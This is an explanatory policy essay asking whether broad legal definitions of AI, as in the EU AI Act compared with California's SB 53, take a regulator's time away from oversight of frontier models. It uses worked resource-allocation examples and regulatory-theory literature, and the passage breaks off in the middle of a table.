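# Do over-broad AI definitions weaken oversight of the most dangerous systems?

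## The argument against broad AI definitions, and how AI laws set their scope

Legislators usually set the scope of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) by defining the term. Some have chosen broad definitions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI broadly enough to include e-mail spam filters and old medical diagnosis programs as well as chatbots. Other laws cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers usually identify by the computing power used to train them. California took this approach in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

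Most critics of wide definitions complain of cost to business or of legal uncertainty. The dilution claim is a different objection, and it concerns safety. It holds that a broad definition, meaning one that also covers much ordinary software such as simple statistical or rule-based tools, reduces the oversight that the most dangerous systems receive. Few writers set the argument out in full. Spelled out, it runs like this:

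1. A broad definition brings many low-risk tools under the law.
2. Those tools create work for the regulator, which has to answer questions, handle complaints and check files.
3. The regulator's enforcement capacity (its staff, money, expertise and legal powers) is limited.
4. The same staff or budget also serves the oversight of frontier models.
5. So frontier models get less oversight than they would have had under a narrower definition.

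Any step leading to the conclusion can fail. Legislators might cover low-risk tools but require nothing of their makers, fund the regulator for its wider job, or hand frontier models to a separate team. A regulator free to choose its cases might leave spam filters alone. Showing that a regulator with a wide remit is overworked also does not prove the conclusion, which holds only if the same regulator would do more about frontier models under a narrower law.

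The political version of the claim is that broad definitions reduce legislators' support for a bill. A bill that covers ordinary software gives many more companies a reason to oppose it. Its sponsors use up support and accept amendments to placate those companies, and the rules for frontier models end up weaker or never pass. This version doesn't depend on how regulators spend their time, because the damage happens before they start work.

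### Scope, definition and duty

Arguments about broad definitions often confuse three parts of a law. The scope clause states what and whom the law applies to, definitions fix the meaning of the words in that clause, and duties are what the law requires people or companies to do.

*Article 2* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the law's scope. It covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, organisations in the EU that use AI systems, importers, distributors and several others. Its exceptions include systems solely for military or national security purposes, systems built only for scientific research, and private non-professional use. The Act defines "AI system" separately.

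*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) focuses on the link between a law's scope clause and its definition of AI. It divides scope into what a law regulates, whom, where and when. On what a law regulates, Schuett argues that lawmakers should write "this regulation applies to AI" only if they can also define AI well, which he doubts anyone can do.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the EU AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires transparency from some others.

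A wide definition alone therefore doesn't establish the dilution claim. A law could cover a million tools but impose no duties on their makers, leaving the regulator little to do beyond explaining which tools count.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system under the Act as a machine-based system built to work more or less autonomously. Such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use. For an explicit or implicit objective, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

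Several of these phrases exclude very little. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and nearly all software runs on a machine. The Commission's guidelines therefore rely mainly on inference. A spam filter qualifies because it learned from messages that people had labelled. An early medical expert system also qualifies, though it learned nothing from data, because it draws conclusions from rules supplied by doctors. The guidelines exclude standard spreadsheets without AI features, database queries, dashboards of sales figures, and chess programs that search through moves with a fixed scoring rule. They also exclude systems that match the performance of a very basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, even if those systems technically use machine learning. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision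 on how to interpret the definition.

California defines a frontier model through three nested categories. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines an "artificial intelligence model" almost as broadly as the EU does, as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning.

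The duties apply only to developers at this innermost level. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, defined as one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

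| System | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet without AI features | Outside the definition, on the Commission's reading | No duties |
| Spam filter that learned from labelled e-mail | AI system, very likely with no duties | "Artificial intelligence model", no duties |
| General-purpose model trained with far less computing power than the frontier | General-purpose AI model, under a chapter of its own | "Foundation model", no duties |
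| General-purpose model above 10^26 operations | General-purpose AI model, presumed to pose "systemic risk" | "Frontier model", with extra duties if the developer is large |

The spam filter meets a broad definition in both laws. In California this has no consequence, because no duty in SB 53 depends on the broad term, "artificial intelligence model". Someone who read only that term would mistake SB 53 for a sweeping law. The dilution claim depends on the breadth of the term used in the scope clause and the duties.

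### When a definition covers too much or too little

Schuett offers the fullest test of a legal definition, with six requirements drawn from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not cover cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases that it does give reason to cover (under-inclusiveness). It should be precise enough that one can tell whether a case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. It should be practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is normally at hand. It should also be flexible enough to still apply as technology changes.

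In his judgement, existing definitions of AI fail the first three of these tests and clearly pass only the last. They cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also miss dangerous systems. For example, a definition that requires AI to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. The same definition can therefore be too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and narrowing it will not necessarily fix either problem.

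Schuett objects to over-inclusion because of proportionality, the EU principle that Union action must not exceed what its objectives require. The principle protects regulated people from needless burdens, so his objection would hold even if the regulator had unlimited staff. The requirement of practicability is closer to the dilution claim, but Schuett justifies it by the efficiency of the courts and does not mention frontier oversight.

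Whether a definition is too broad also depends on what the law is for. In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, the British exam authorities used an algorithm to set school grades. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, points out that the algorithm's statistical methods were decades old, and that the resulting row over bias ended with senior civil servants resigning. A law against catastrophic accidents has no reason to cover such a tool, but a law against unfair decisions plainly does. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights together, so some of the breadth that looks excessive from the standpoint of frontier safety is deliberate.

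Schuett proposes dropping the word "AI" from scope clauses and instead naming the particular technical approaches, applications or capabilities that create risk. He prefers to combine these, as in a rule for law-enforcement facial recognition that uses supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition reduces over-inclusion but can only worsen under-inclusion. His example rule would miss a police system that learned to recognise faces by another method. He partly concedes this, since by his own scoring none of the three kinds of definition avoids under-inclusion when used alone.

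### Who makes which part of the argument

Early critics of the EU definition were responding to an earlier text, the Commission's 2021 draft, which covered software built with any technique on an annexed list, including simple statistical methods. Barczentewicz (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, called that definition "so sweeping" that it would regulate a broad array of software. This is the first step of the dilution claim, but the harm he drew from it was expense for the European economy, and he wanted a narrower definition to make the law cheaper and better targeted. Schuett, in a revision of his paper that covers the same draft, was less alarmed. He thought the word "AI" in it was an "empty shell", with the lists of techniques and high-risk uses mainly determining its scope.

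*Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, an essay by a former regulatory lawyer, makes the same complaint about American definitions. Its example is autocorrect in Microsoft Word, which would count as AI because it makes recommendations. The essay predicts years of litigation until courts narrow the term. Lawsuits use up a regulator's time, so this bears on the second step, but the essay does not discuss frontier oversight. In comments to a US House committee on privacy legislation, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) likewise warned that overly broad AI language could "complicate enforcement". It proposed a privacy law that does not mention AI.

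People who want strong rules for frontier models mostly argue for singling those models out. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that general-purpose systems need particular attention because they could be the most dangerous if misused (testimony on openparliament.ca). He added that heavier oversight of them would encourage developers to build specialised systems. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that at least some policies should treat foundation models as a category of their own. Someone could hold both views and still favour a broad law for everything else. The dilution claim assumes that frontier models deserve more of a regulator's attention than most software. Both views support that assumption, but neither establishes whether a broad definition takes any of that attention away.

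The closest support for the political version of the argument comes from the history of California's SB 53. The governor had vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, after a backlash from industry, academics and public-interest groups. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI edited by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, Miranda Bogen describes SB 53's frontier definition as narrow "on purpose". She suggests this was perhaps partly to defend the bill against claims that it would burden innovation. That suggests drafters saw broad scope as a political liability. It is weaker evidence that broad AI definitions sink frontier rules, because SB 1047 was itself a frontier bill, and its final text covered only models above a high threshold of computing power and cost. OpenAI and industry groups also opposed SB 53, objecting to its obligations.

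O'Shaughnessy, by contrast, thinks regulators should start from a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement would otherwise be unworkable, or where a harm is specific to complex systems. He grants that leaving out simple algorithms can make a law easier to enforce, and his opening example shows the difficulty of including them. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017. A city agency objected that the definition might include formulas in spreadsheets, and by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force had narrowed its ambitions to working out which systems should be subject to oversight. Because the task force had no frontier models to oversee, the case supports the claim that broad definitions create extra work, but not the claim that this work draws attention away from the most dangerous systems.

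Defenders of broad coverage reply that a wide law builds institutions whose staff, expertise and inspection habits can then support frontier oversight. Their other main argument is that narrow definitions encourage companies to rename, redesign or restructure systems to avoid the law.

### "AI" too broad, or "frontier model" too broad

A separate complaint, easily confused with the dilution claim, is that lawmakers define "frontier model" too broadly. Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes this argument in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026. According to the paper, three US states and the EU now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. She argues that over-inclusion in these laws acts as a tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and "dilutes the distinction" between frontier models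 and other capable AI. She worries that fixed compute thresholds will cover more models as training runs grow, a concern that applies whether or not a law also covers spam filters.

The remedies differ too. Raising a compute threshold, or replacing it with a test of capabilities, would not narrow a definition that covers autocorrect, and rewriting the general definition of AI would leave the threshold for frontier models unchanged. Critics can make both complaints. *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* calls the general definitions nearly meaningless and the compute thresholds arbitrary.

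Drafters of frontier laws have had to choose whether to risk covering too many models or too few. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, traces this choice through SB 1047. The May 2024 version also covered models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold, so that it would not miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. The final version dropped this test and required a training cost above $100 million, to avoid covering models that had become cheap to train. SB 53 has no such cost floor, but its legislative findings show a similar preference for narrower coverage. The legislature wrote of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that would need further legislation.

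For the dilution argument, over-broad definitions of "frontier model" and "AI" differ mainly in who does the extra work. If "frontier model" covers too much, the extra cases go to the people who oversee frontier models, so the fourth step of the chain holds almost automatically. An over-broad definition of "AI" may instead create work for other regulators. Under the EU Act, national market surveillance authorities share the supervision of AI systems with the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A broad general definition could overload a national authority with minor cases without affecting the Commission's model specialists, unless the two share funding or scarce experts.

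## How a broad definition creates work for a regulator

The work a definition creates for a regulator depends on what a company must do once its product meets that definition. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company has to answer up to five questions about a tool: whether it is an AI system, whether it does something the Act bans, whether it is high-risk, whether the company owes people a disclosure, and whether there is a general-purpose AI model behind it. The answers place the tool in a group of systems that carry the same obligations.

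A company answers the questions itself, and no authority has to approve its answers before the tool goes on sale. This is true whether the tool is a sales forecast in a spreadsheet, a spam filter, a program that ranks job applicants' CVs, or a chatbot built on a frontier language model.

### Four tools under the EU Act

The spreadsheet is not an AI system if it predicts tomorrow's sales by averaging past sales, a method the European Commission's guidelines list among the "trivial predictors" outside the definition. A spreadsheet with a machine-learning feature might be covered. The spam filter and the chatbot are both AI systems. Whether the CV ranker is one depends on how its maker built it. A ranker that learned from past hiring decisions is an AI system. A scoring form that gives five points for a degree and two for each year of experience probably isn't, because a recital of the Act leaves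 out software that only executes rules written by people. At this stage, the regulator only has to explain the definition. Companies don't have to report that a tool is AI, and no authority keeps a general list of AI systems.

The bans cover particular practices, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The spam filter does none of these things. The CV ranker is lawful unless its maker adds something like a feature that reads candidates' emotions from interview videos. The chatbot's maker has more to check because of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which legislators adopted in July 2026. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system meant for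 other purposes if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Authorities enforce the bans by investigating after the fact.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. Recruitment is on that list, so the CV ranker is high-risk. From December 2027, after a delay, its provider will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. The provider checks its own compliance. The Commission runs the database, and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand documents, inspect the system and impose fines. The spam filter isn't high-risk, and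 neither is the chatbot, unless someone offers it for a listed purpose such as screening applicants.

The disclosure rules apply mainly to the chatbot. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. The Commission must encourage codes of practice on marking and assess whether following them is enough to comply.

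The last question applies only to the model behind the chatbot. The model's provider must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The AI Office supervises these duties directly, and they don't depend on the definition of "AI system".

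| Tool | AI system? | Banned? | High-risk? | Disclosure? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that averages past sales | No | – | – | – | – |
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CV ranker that learned from past hiring | Yes | Not unless it does something like emotion recognition | Yes | Not under these rules | No |
| Chatbot on a frontier model | Yes | Not with adequate safeguards | Only if offered for a listed use | Yes | Yes, with presumed systemic risk |

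The spam filter is in scope but carries almost no duties. The Commission's statement that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements is based on the bans, the high-risk rules and the disclosure rules. It leaves out Article 4, the one duty that follows from the definition alone, which applies to everyone who provides or professionally uses any AI system. Article 4 originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Under the Digital Omnibus, they now need only take measures to support that literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and had burdened smaller ones in particular. They didn't mention any strain on regulators.

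### From the 2021 draft to the Commission's guidelines

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI differently, as any software that was built with a technique listed in its Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. Annex I listed machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The last category covers a great deal of ordinary programming.

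In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2022) set out an objection he had presented in May 2021 to a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees. He argued that the proposal would classify any program that computes a mean as AI, because computing a mean is a statistical procedure. He concluded that the proposal covered almost all software and exposed every company that used software to unforeseeable risks.

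Read literally, the annex probably did cover calculating a mean, as he said. But the conclusion about risk doesn't follow, because the heaviest duties in the draft already depended on a system's purpose. A company that calculated its average delivery time would have been covered by the law but would have had almost no duties under it.

Glauner also made an early version of the argument about enforcement capacity. The draft gave authorities access to the data and documentation of high-risk systems. He wrote that to use this power, the Commission would practically have to bring together the AI expertise of all European companies and universities and spend hundreds of billions of euros on infrastructure. He gave no calculation for this figure, and he seems to have assumed that authorities would examine everything they had the power to examine, which regulators rarely do. His concern was the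 burden of the high-risk rules, which would have remained under a narrower definition of AI.

Legislators dropped the annex from the final Act. The definition now depends on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and it no longer lists statistics as a separate category. It follows an updated definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An older OECD definition mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions, and O'Shaughnessy noted in 2022 that it arguably left out systems that generate content. A narrow list of outputs could have excluded the chatbots that now worry legislators most.

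Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the final definition still extends to almost all software because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and makes adaptiveness optional. Ebers is a law professor who acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association. His main complaint is that the high-risk rules mostly address problems of machine learning, such as opacity and unpredictability, yet impose the same requirements on a predictable program that follows fixed logic if someone uses it for a listed purpose. He quotes another scholar, Thibault Schrepel, who wrote that the Act "indirectly sanctions those that are safer and easier to control".

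The Commission's guidelines, issued after Ebers wrote, answer part of his criticism. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version that July. The guidelines exclude some systems that the Commission concedes have a narrow capacity to infer, such as certain tools for speeding up mathematical optimisation. They also exclude simple averages, so Glauner's program for computing a mean is no longer AI on the Commission's reading, though a court could still disagree.

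The guidelines don't resolve Ebers's complaint about predictable systems in sensitive uses, because expert systems still count as AI. The Act does reduce the burden a little by applying its data-quality rules only to testing data when the makers of a high-risk system did not train a model. Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of the problem through guidelines and other implementing measures, without changing the law.

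He objects to the broad definition and describes risk-based regulation as a way to target enforcement, but that doesn't make him a supporter of the dilution claim, because he also objects to the Act's special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. He considers systemic risk too vague to regulate in this way, and the 10^25 threshold a political compromise that France and Germany shaped to protect two European start-ups. Someone with his views would want less regulation of both spam filters and frontier models.

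After pressure from civil society groups, New York City's council created a task force to address the city's use of automated decision systems. The task force had to settle which systems were in scope before it could do anything else, and according to O'Shaughnessy, it stalled over the definition.

The city lost advice, since a task force has no inspections to postpone. The EU also took almost four years to get from its first definition, in April 2021, to draft guidelines, but legislators negotiated the rest of the Act in that time. They could leave the edges of the definition vague because most of the Act's duties depend on its risk tiers.

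### How many systems are high-risk

Since the duties are concentrated in the high-risk tier, the number of systems in it matters more to a regulator than the number that count as AI. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk so that it could estimate the law's costs. Nobody had counted the systems. The evidence behind the categories was also thin. Ebers quotes the Commission's admission in the same document that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce.

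In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, classified 106 AI systems used in business functions under the draft rules. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. Even the bottom of that range is above the Commission's highest estimate.

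The gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The 106 systems were not a random sample of what European companies use, and the collection counts a rare hiring tool the same as a spam filter that runs in nearly every office, so the figures don't show what share of all AI in use is high-risk. In addition, appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act, before legislators had settled the final exemptions.

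The unclear cases are the more useful finding because they show where companies and regulators will need to talk to each other. Many concerned employment, critical infrastructure or product safety. The European Union's Digital Omnibus has since amended the definition of a "safety component" in product safety, because the old wording did not let providers tell whether their systems qualified and so risked making too many systems high-risk. An AI feature that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. That exception can still be disputed, because a feature that adjusts a machine's speed to save energy might be harmless in one factory and dangerous in another.

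A national authority responsible for 1,000 AI systems might have to oversee 50 high-risk systems at the Commission's lowest estimate, or 580 at the top of appliedAI's range. A narrower definition of AI would do little to close that gap, because the doubtful systems in appliedAI's exercise had already been classified as AI, and only their risk category was unclear.

### Where breadth still takes up effort

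The most visible work created by the broad definition itself is writing guidance. The Act obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on what an AI system is, and the result runs to twelve pages. Writing them was mostly a one-off task, since the same document serves ten companies or a million. But the guidelines won't settle every case, because the Commission says that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside the definition is possible and that each system needs its own assessment. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission intends to update the text as new questions and uses come up. It also runs an AI Act Service Desk, where companies can send in questions about the law. That work grows with the number of companies that aren't sure whether the law applies to them.

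The change to the literacy duty moved some of the effort from companies to public bodies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations. Both must address a very wide audience because the duty covers everyone who provides or professionally uses AI. This is probably the Act's clearest example of a broad definition directly creating work for public bodies, though the work is modest and closer to an information campaign than to inspections.

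Lawyers at Linklaters doubt that the definition causes much trouble in practice. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, they complain that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey", but note that the Act's main obligations fall on a few narrow categories. They say sophisticated technology in those categories will often clearly be AI, and outside them, whether a system counts as AI is "largely academic".

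This seems right about spam filters, but less so about simple tools with serious uses. Suppose a company ranks CVs with logistic regression, an old statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The guidelines mention logistic regression in a passage on software that falls outside the definition, and the company could argue that its ranker does too. An authority could reply that the passage concerns software for speeding up or approximating such methods, and that the Commission elsewhere gives a hiring recommendation as an example of an AI system's output.

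The company has a strong reason to fight, because the answer determines whether all the high-risk duties apply. An authority could spend months on such a case, but the tool would merit the attention, since unfair hiring is one of the harms the Act exists to prevent. A narrower definition might not reduce the work, because companies near the new line would have the same reason to argue.

Registrations come from the exemptions to the high-risk tier. A tool that only finds duplicate job applications falls into a listed area, but its provider can declare that it poses no significant risk. The provider must then write down its reasoning and register the tool. The CV ranker can't use this exemption because it profiles individuals. Ebers cites duplicate detection as an example of how the list catches harmless software and leaves the provider to prove it harmless. In 2026 legislators shortened the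 registration form but kept the requirement to register, which they consider crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

The database therefore fills up with systems that their providers describe as harmless. Receiving an entry takes an authority almost no work. Checking one takes more, but the Act requires an evaluation only when the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider has misclassified its system. Entries from honest providers of harmless tools could stay in the database for years without anyone having to read them.

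Regulators have less control over complaints. Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, whatever the system's tier. The authority has to take complaints into account and handle them under set procedures, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate each one. Someone who has read that spam filters are AI might well complain that their e-mails keep landing in other people's spam folders. An official would have to read the complaint and work out that no rule applies. If the definition left out spam filters, the official could reject it a little faster, so a broad definition adds much work here only if it attracts many more complaints.

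The AI Office can also choose whether to act on complaints from the public. But when a national authority asks it to look into a system that the Office supervises, the European Union's Digital Omnibus requires it to say within four months whether it will act, and to give reasons if it won't. The national authority must first set out the facts and explain why it suspects a breach, which should keep out most requests about harmless tools.

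The dilution claim depends on which systems the Office supervises. Some are systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a frontier developer's chatbot. Others are AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which may have nothing to do with frontier models. The office that oversees the most capable models therefore also supervises a spam filter on such a platform, although the Act gives it very little to enforce against the filter.

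## When a wider remit takes effort away from the most dangerous systems

The AI Office's authority over a platform's spam filter weakens frontier oversight only if officials spend hours on the filter that they would otherwise have spent on frontier models. A simple model of how a regulator divides its time helps to show when a wider remit does this damage. All the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

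### A regulator free to choose its cases

A regulator with 40 officers who each work 1,600 hours a year has 64,000 hours to divide among classes of systems, such as frontier models and hiring tools. Officers deal with the worst problems in each class first, so each extra hour prevents a little less harm than the one before. The regulator prevents the most harm when the last hour it spends on each class prevents the same amount. If the last hour on frontier models prevented more harm than the last hour on hiring tools, the regulator could prevent more by moving an hour from hiring tools to frontier models.

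Spending h₁ hours on the first class prevents harm B₁(h₁), spending h₂ hours on the second prevents B₂(h₂), and so on. The regulator maximizes the sum B₁(h₁) + B₂(h₂) + … using at most 64,000 hours. At the best division, one more hour would prevent the same amount of harm in every class that gets any hours. A class gets none if even its first hour would prevent less than that.

Suppose h hours on frontier models prevent 2√h units of harm, and h hours on hiring tools prevent √h units. Under a law that covers only frontier models, all 64,000 hours go to them and prevent about 506 units. A broader law adds hiring tools but no staff. The regulator now prevents the most harm by spending 51,200 hours on frontier models and 12,800 on hiring tools. This prevents about 453 units of harm from frontier models and 113 from hiring tools, 566 in all.

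In this example, frontier models get 20% fewer hours than before and the regulator prevents 11% less harm from them, so the dilution claim is literally true. But total harm prevented rises by 12%, because the regulator moved the time to hiring tools, where the first hours prevent far more harm than the last hours on frontier models did.

This result doesn't depend on square roots. A regulator that can choose its cases freely and chooses well cannot do worse overall under a wider remit, because it could still spend its hours exactly as it would have under the narrow law. In the example, the last hour spent on either frontier models or hiring tools prevents about 0.004 units of harm. The first hour on spam filters would probably prevent less than that, so the regulator would spend no time on them, even if the law covered a million.

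"Overall" implies a common scale for harms as different as a catastrophic accident and an unfair rejection letter. Choosing that scale is political. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, write that setting priorities involves "inescapably normative and political choices". Someone who cares mostly about catastrophe would give frontier models much more weight. If an hour on them counted for twenty times as much as an hour on hiring tools, instead of twice as much, hiring tools would get only about 160 of the 64,000 hours. That person could still object to a broad law, arguing that legislators who give a regulator many purposes will expect it to pursue all of them.

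*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) points out that regulators have always been selective, because none can enforce every rule in every firm all the time. Under risk-based regulation, which had spread to many countries by then, they select openly by identifying the threats to their objectives, scoring firms by likelihood and impact, and sending inspectors where the scores are high. This is close to the rule in the model. The paper also notes that resources don't always follow the scores in practice, and that the banking crisis of 2007–9 damaged the reputation of the British version. A regulator that misjudges where the harm lies can waste its hours whether the law is broad or narrow.

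### Work that the law makes compulsory

Now suppose the broad law also requires 10,000 companies to submit a filing and the regulator to check each one. At two hours each, the checks take 20,000 hours, or 31% of the regulator's total hours. The regulator divides the remaining 44,000 hours as before.

| | Hours on frontier models | Hours on hiring tools | Hours on filings | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
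| Narrow law | 64,000 | – | – | 506 |
| Broad law, free choice | 51,200 | 12,800 | – | 566 |
| Broad law, 10,000 compulsory filings | 35,200 | 8,800 | 20,000 | 469 |

Under the broad definition, the regulator spends 45% fewer hours on frontier models and prevents less harm than it did under the narrow law, even counting what it achieves on hiring tools. The size of the loss depends on the amount of compulsory work. With 6,400 filings instead of 10,000, the regulator would prevent as much harm as it did under the narrow law, and with fewer it would prevent more.

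The example is harsh in assuming that checking a filing prevents no harm. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland dealt with sites they considered low-risk. Officials said they noticed changes in risk mainly through inspections and regular reports, and often only after someone complained. Some of the time officers spend on routine paperwork is therefore worthwhile.

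In the same study, Black and Baldwin call moving resources to high risks a "zero-sum game", because the resources have to come from somewhere else, and say that policy documents tend to underplay this. They also found that regulators are not always free to move resources, because legislation commonly requires them to oversee activities that their own analysis would drop altogether. Most of the agencies followed the legislation in organising their teams by activity, so separate teams might visit one farm several times a year to look at different things. Black and Baldwin thought this was potentially an overuse of resources for low-risk activities.

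Black and Baldwin's evidence is about waste on low-risk sites. They did not measure whether high-risk sites suffered, and the officials they surveyed were reasonably content with how their agencies used resources. Black and Baldwin discount that contentment somewhat, because satisfied officials may not have thought critically and senior policy staff were less satisfied than field officers.

The number of systems an AI law covers matters less than what the regulator must do about each one. If officers could deal with a filing in fifteen minutes, 10,000 filings would take 2,500 hours, or 4% of their combined working hours for the year. If they could leave most filings unopened, the work would take almost no time. The EU AI Act is closer to the second case, apart from a few firmer duties such as the AI Office's four-month deadline for answering national authorities.

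Black and Baldwin give several reasons why a regulator would also be unwise to spend nothing on low risks, even where the law allowed it. Thousands of farms that each release a little effluent can together pollute a river. The public may care about noise, smells and other problems that a regulator scores as minor, and withdraw its support if they are ignored. After an accident at a site that nobody had inspected, officials will struggle to explain why it was a low priority.

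They also separate activities that could never do much harm from those that are low-risk only because someone manages them well. Spam filters seem to belong to the first group. A chatbot that stays harmless because its maker maintains the safeguards belongs to the second, and a regulator that stopped checking it might not notice if the maker became careless. Some of the regulator's time that a broad law diverts from frontier models would go to overseeing systems like this chatbot.

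### Strict rules can crowd out other rules

The 20,000 hours in the example come from 10,000 filings at two hours each. The legal definition mostly determines how many filings there are, and the strictness of the duties determines how long each takes. A well-known argument in regulatory theory, that overregulation causes underregulation, is about the time each filing takes. It can sound like the dilution claim, but it leads to different advice.

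In *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), an essay on how regulation can defeat its own purpose, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that if a legislature orders very strict controls on every hazard an agency takes up, the agency may take up very few.

In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff had already explained how this happens. His main case was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on toxic substances in American workplaces. Until the Reagan administration, OSHA usually sought the strictest standard it could defend in court. Strict standards needed more evidence to survive lawsuits and White House review, so each one took longer and used more staff. By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding. The federal research institute that advises it had recommended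 more than thirty other limits that OSHA had not acted on.

Mendeloff compared issuing one standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% with issuing five that each cut it by 50%. The last few percentage points of reduction are usually the most expensive, so he thought the five looser standards would very likely prevent deaths at a lower average cost. He wanted agencies to regulate more hazards less strictly. Applied to AI, his reasoning would favour keeping a broad definition and lightening the duties, rather than narrowing the definition as supporters of the dilution claim want.

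In one of Mendeloff's examples, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate about 55,000 existing chemicals, and five years later the agency had made rules for asbestos, PCBs and chlorofluorocarbons. Mendeloff reports that chemical industry representatives blamed the rigorous procedure for ordering tests, which they said kept the agency to two or three test rules a year. The industry had an interest in looser procedures, but its explanation would apply equally to a law that covered 500 chemicals, so the broad remit may not have caused the slow pace.

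He found the logic strong for the idea that agencies should regulate more widely if they regulate less strictly. But he conceded a "much weaker empirical case" for the claim that strictness had actually cost many lives, and he listed other causes of delay, including a shortage of good staff and uncertainty about health effects. His later book on the subject, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988), uses OSHA as its case.

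Mendeloff suspected that politics imposes a similar trade-off. He thought many people who would accept a rule costing an industry $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would balk at spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same. The political version of the dilution claim depends on a limit like this on the total cost that voters and legislators will accept. Mendeloff offered the idea as a conjecture and did not estimate the limit.

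### Finding the dangerous systems

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator knows which systems are dangerous. A wide remit does more damage if the regulator has to screen everything the law covers to find them.

Suppose 10 systems are dangerous, and a quick check flags 90% of dangerous systems (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Officers then spend 20 hours investigating each flagged system. The table compares the average results under a law that covers 100 systems and one that covers 10,000.

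| | 100 systems covered | 10,000 systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
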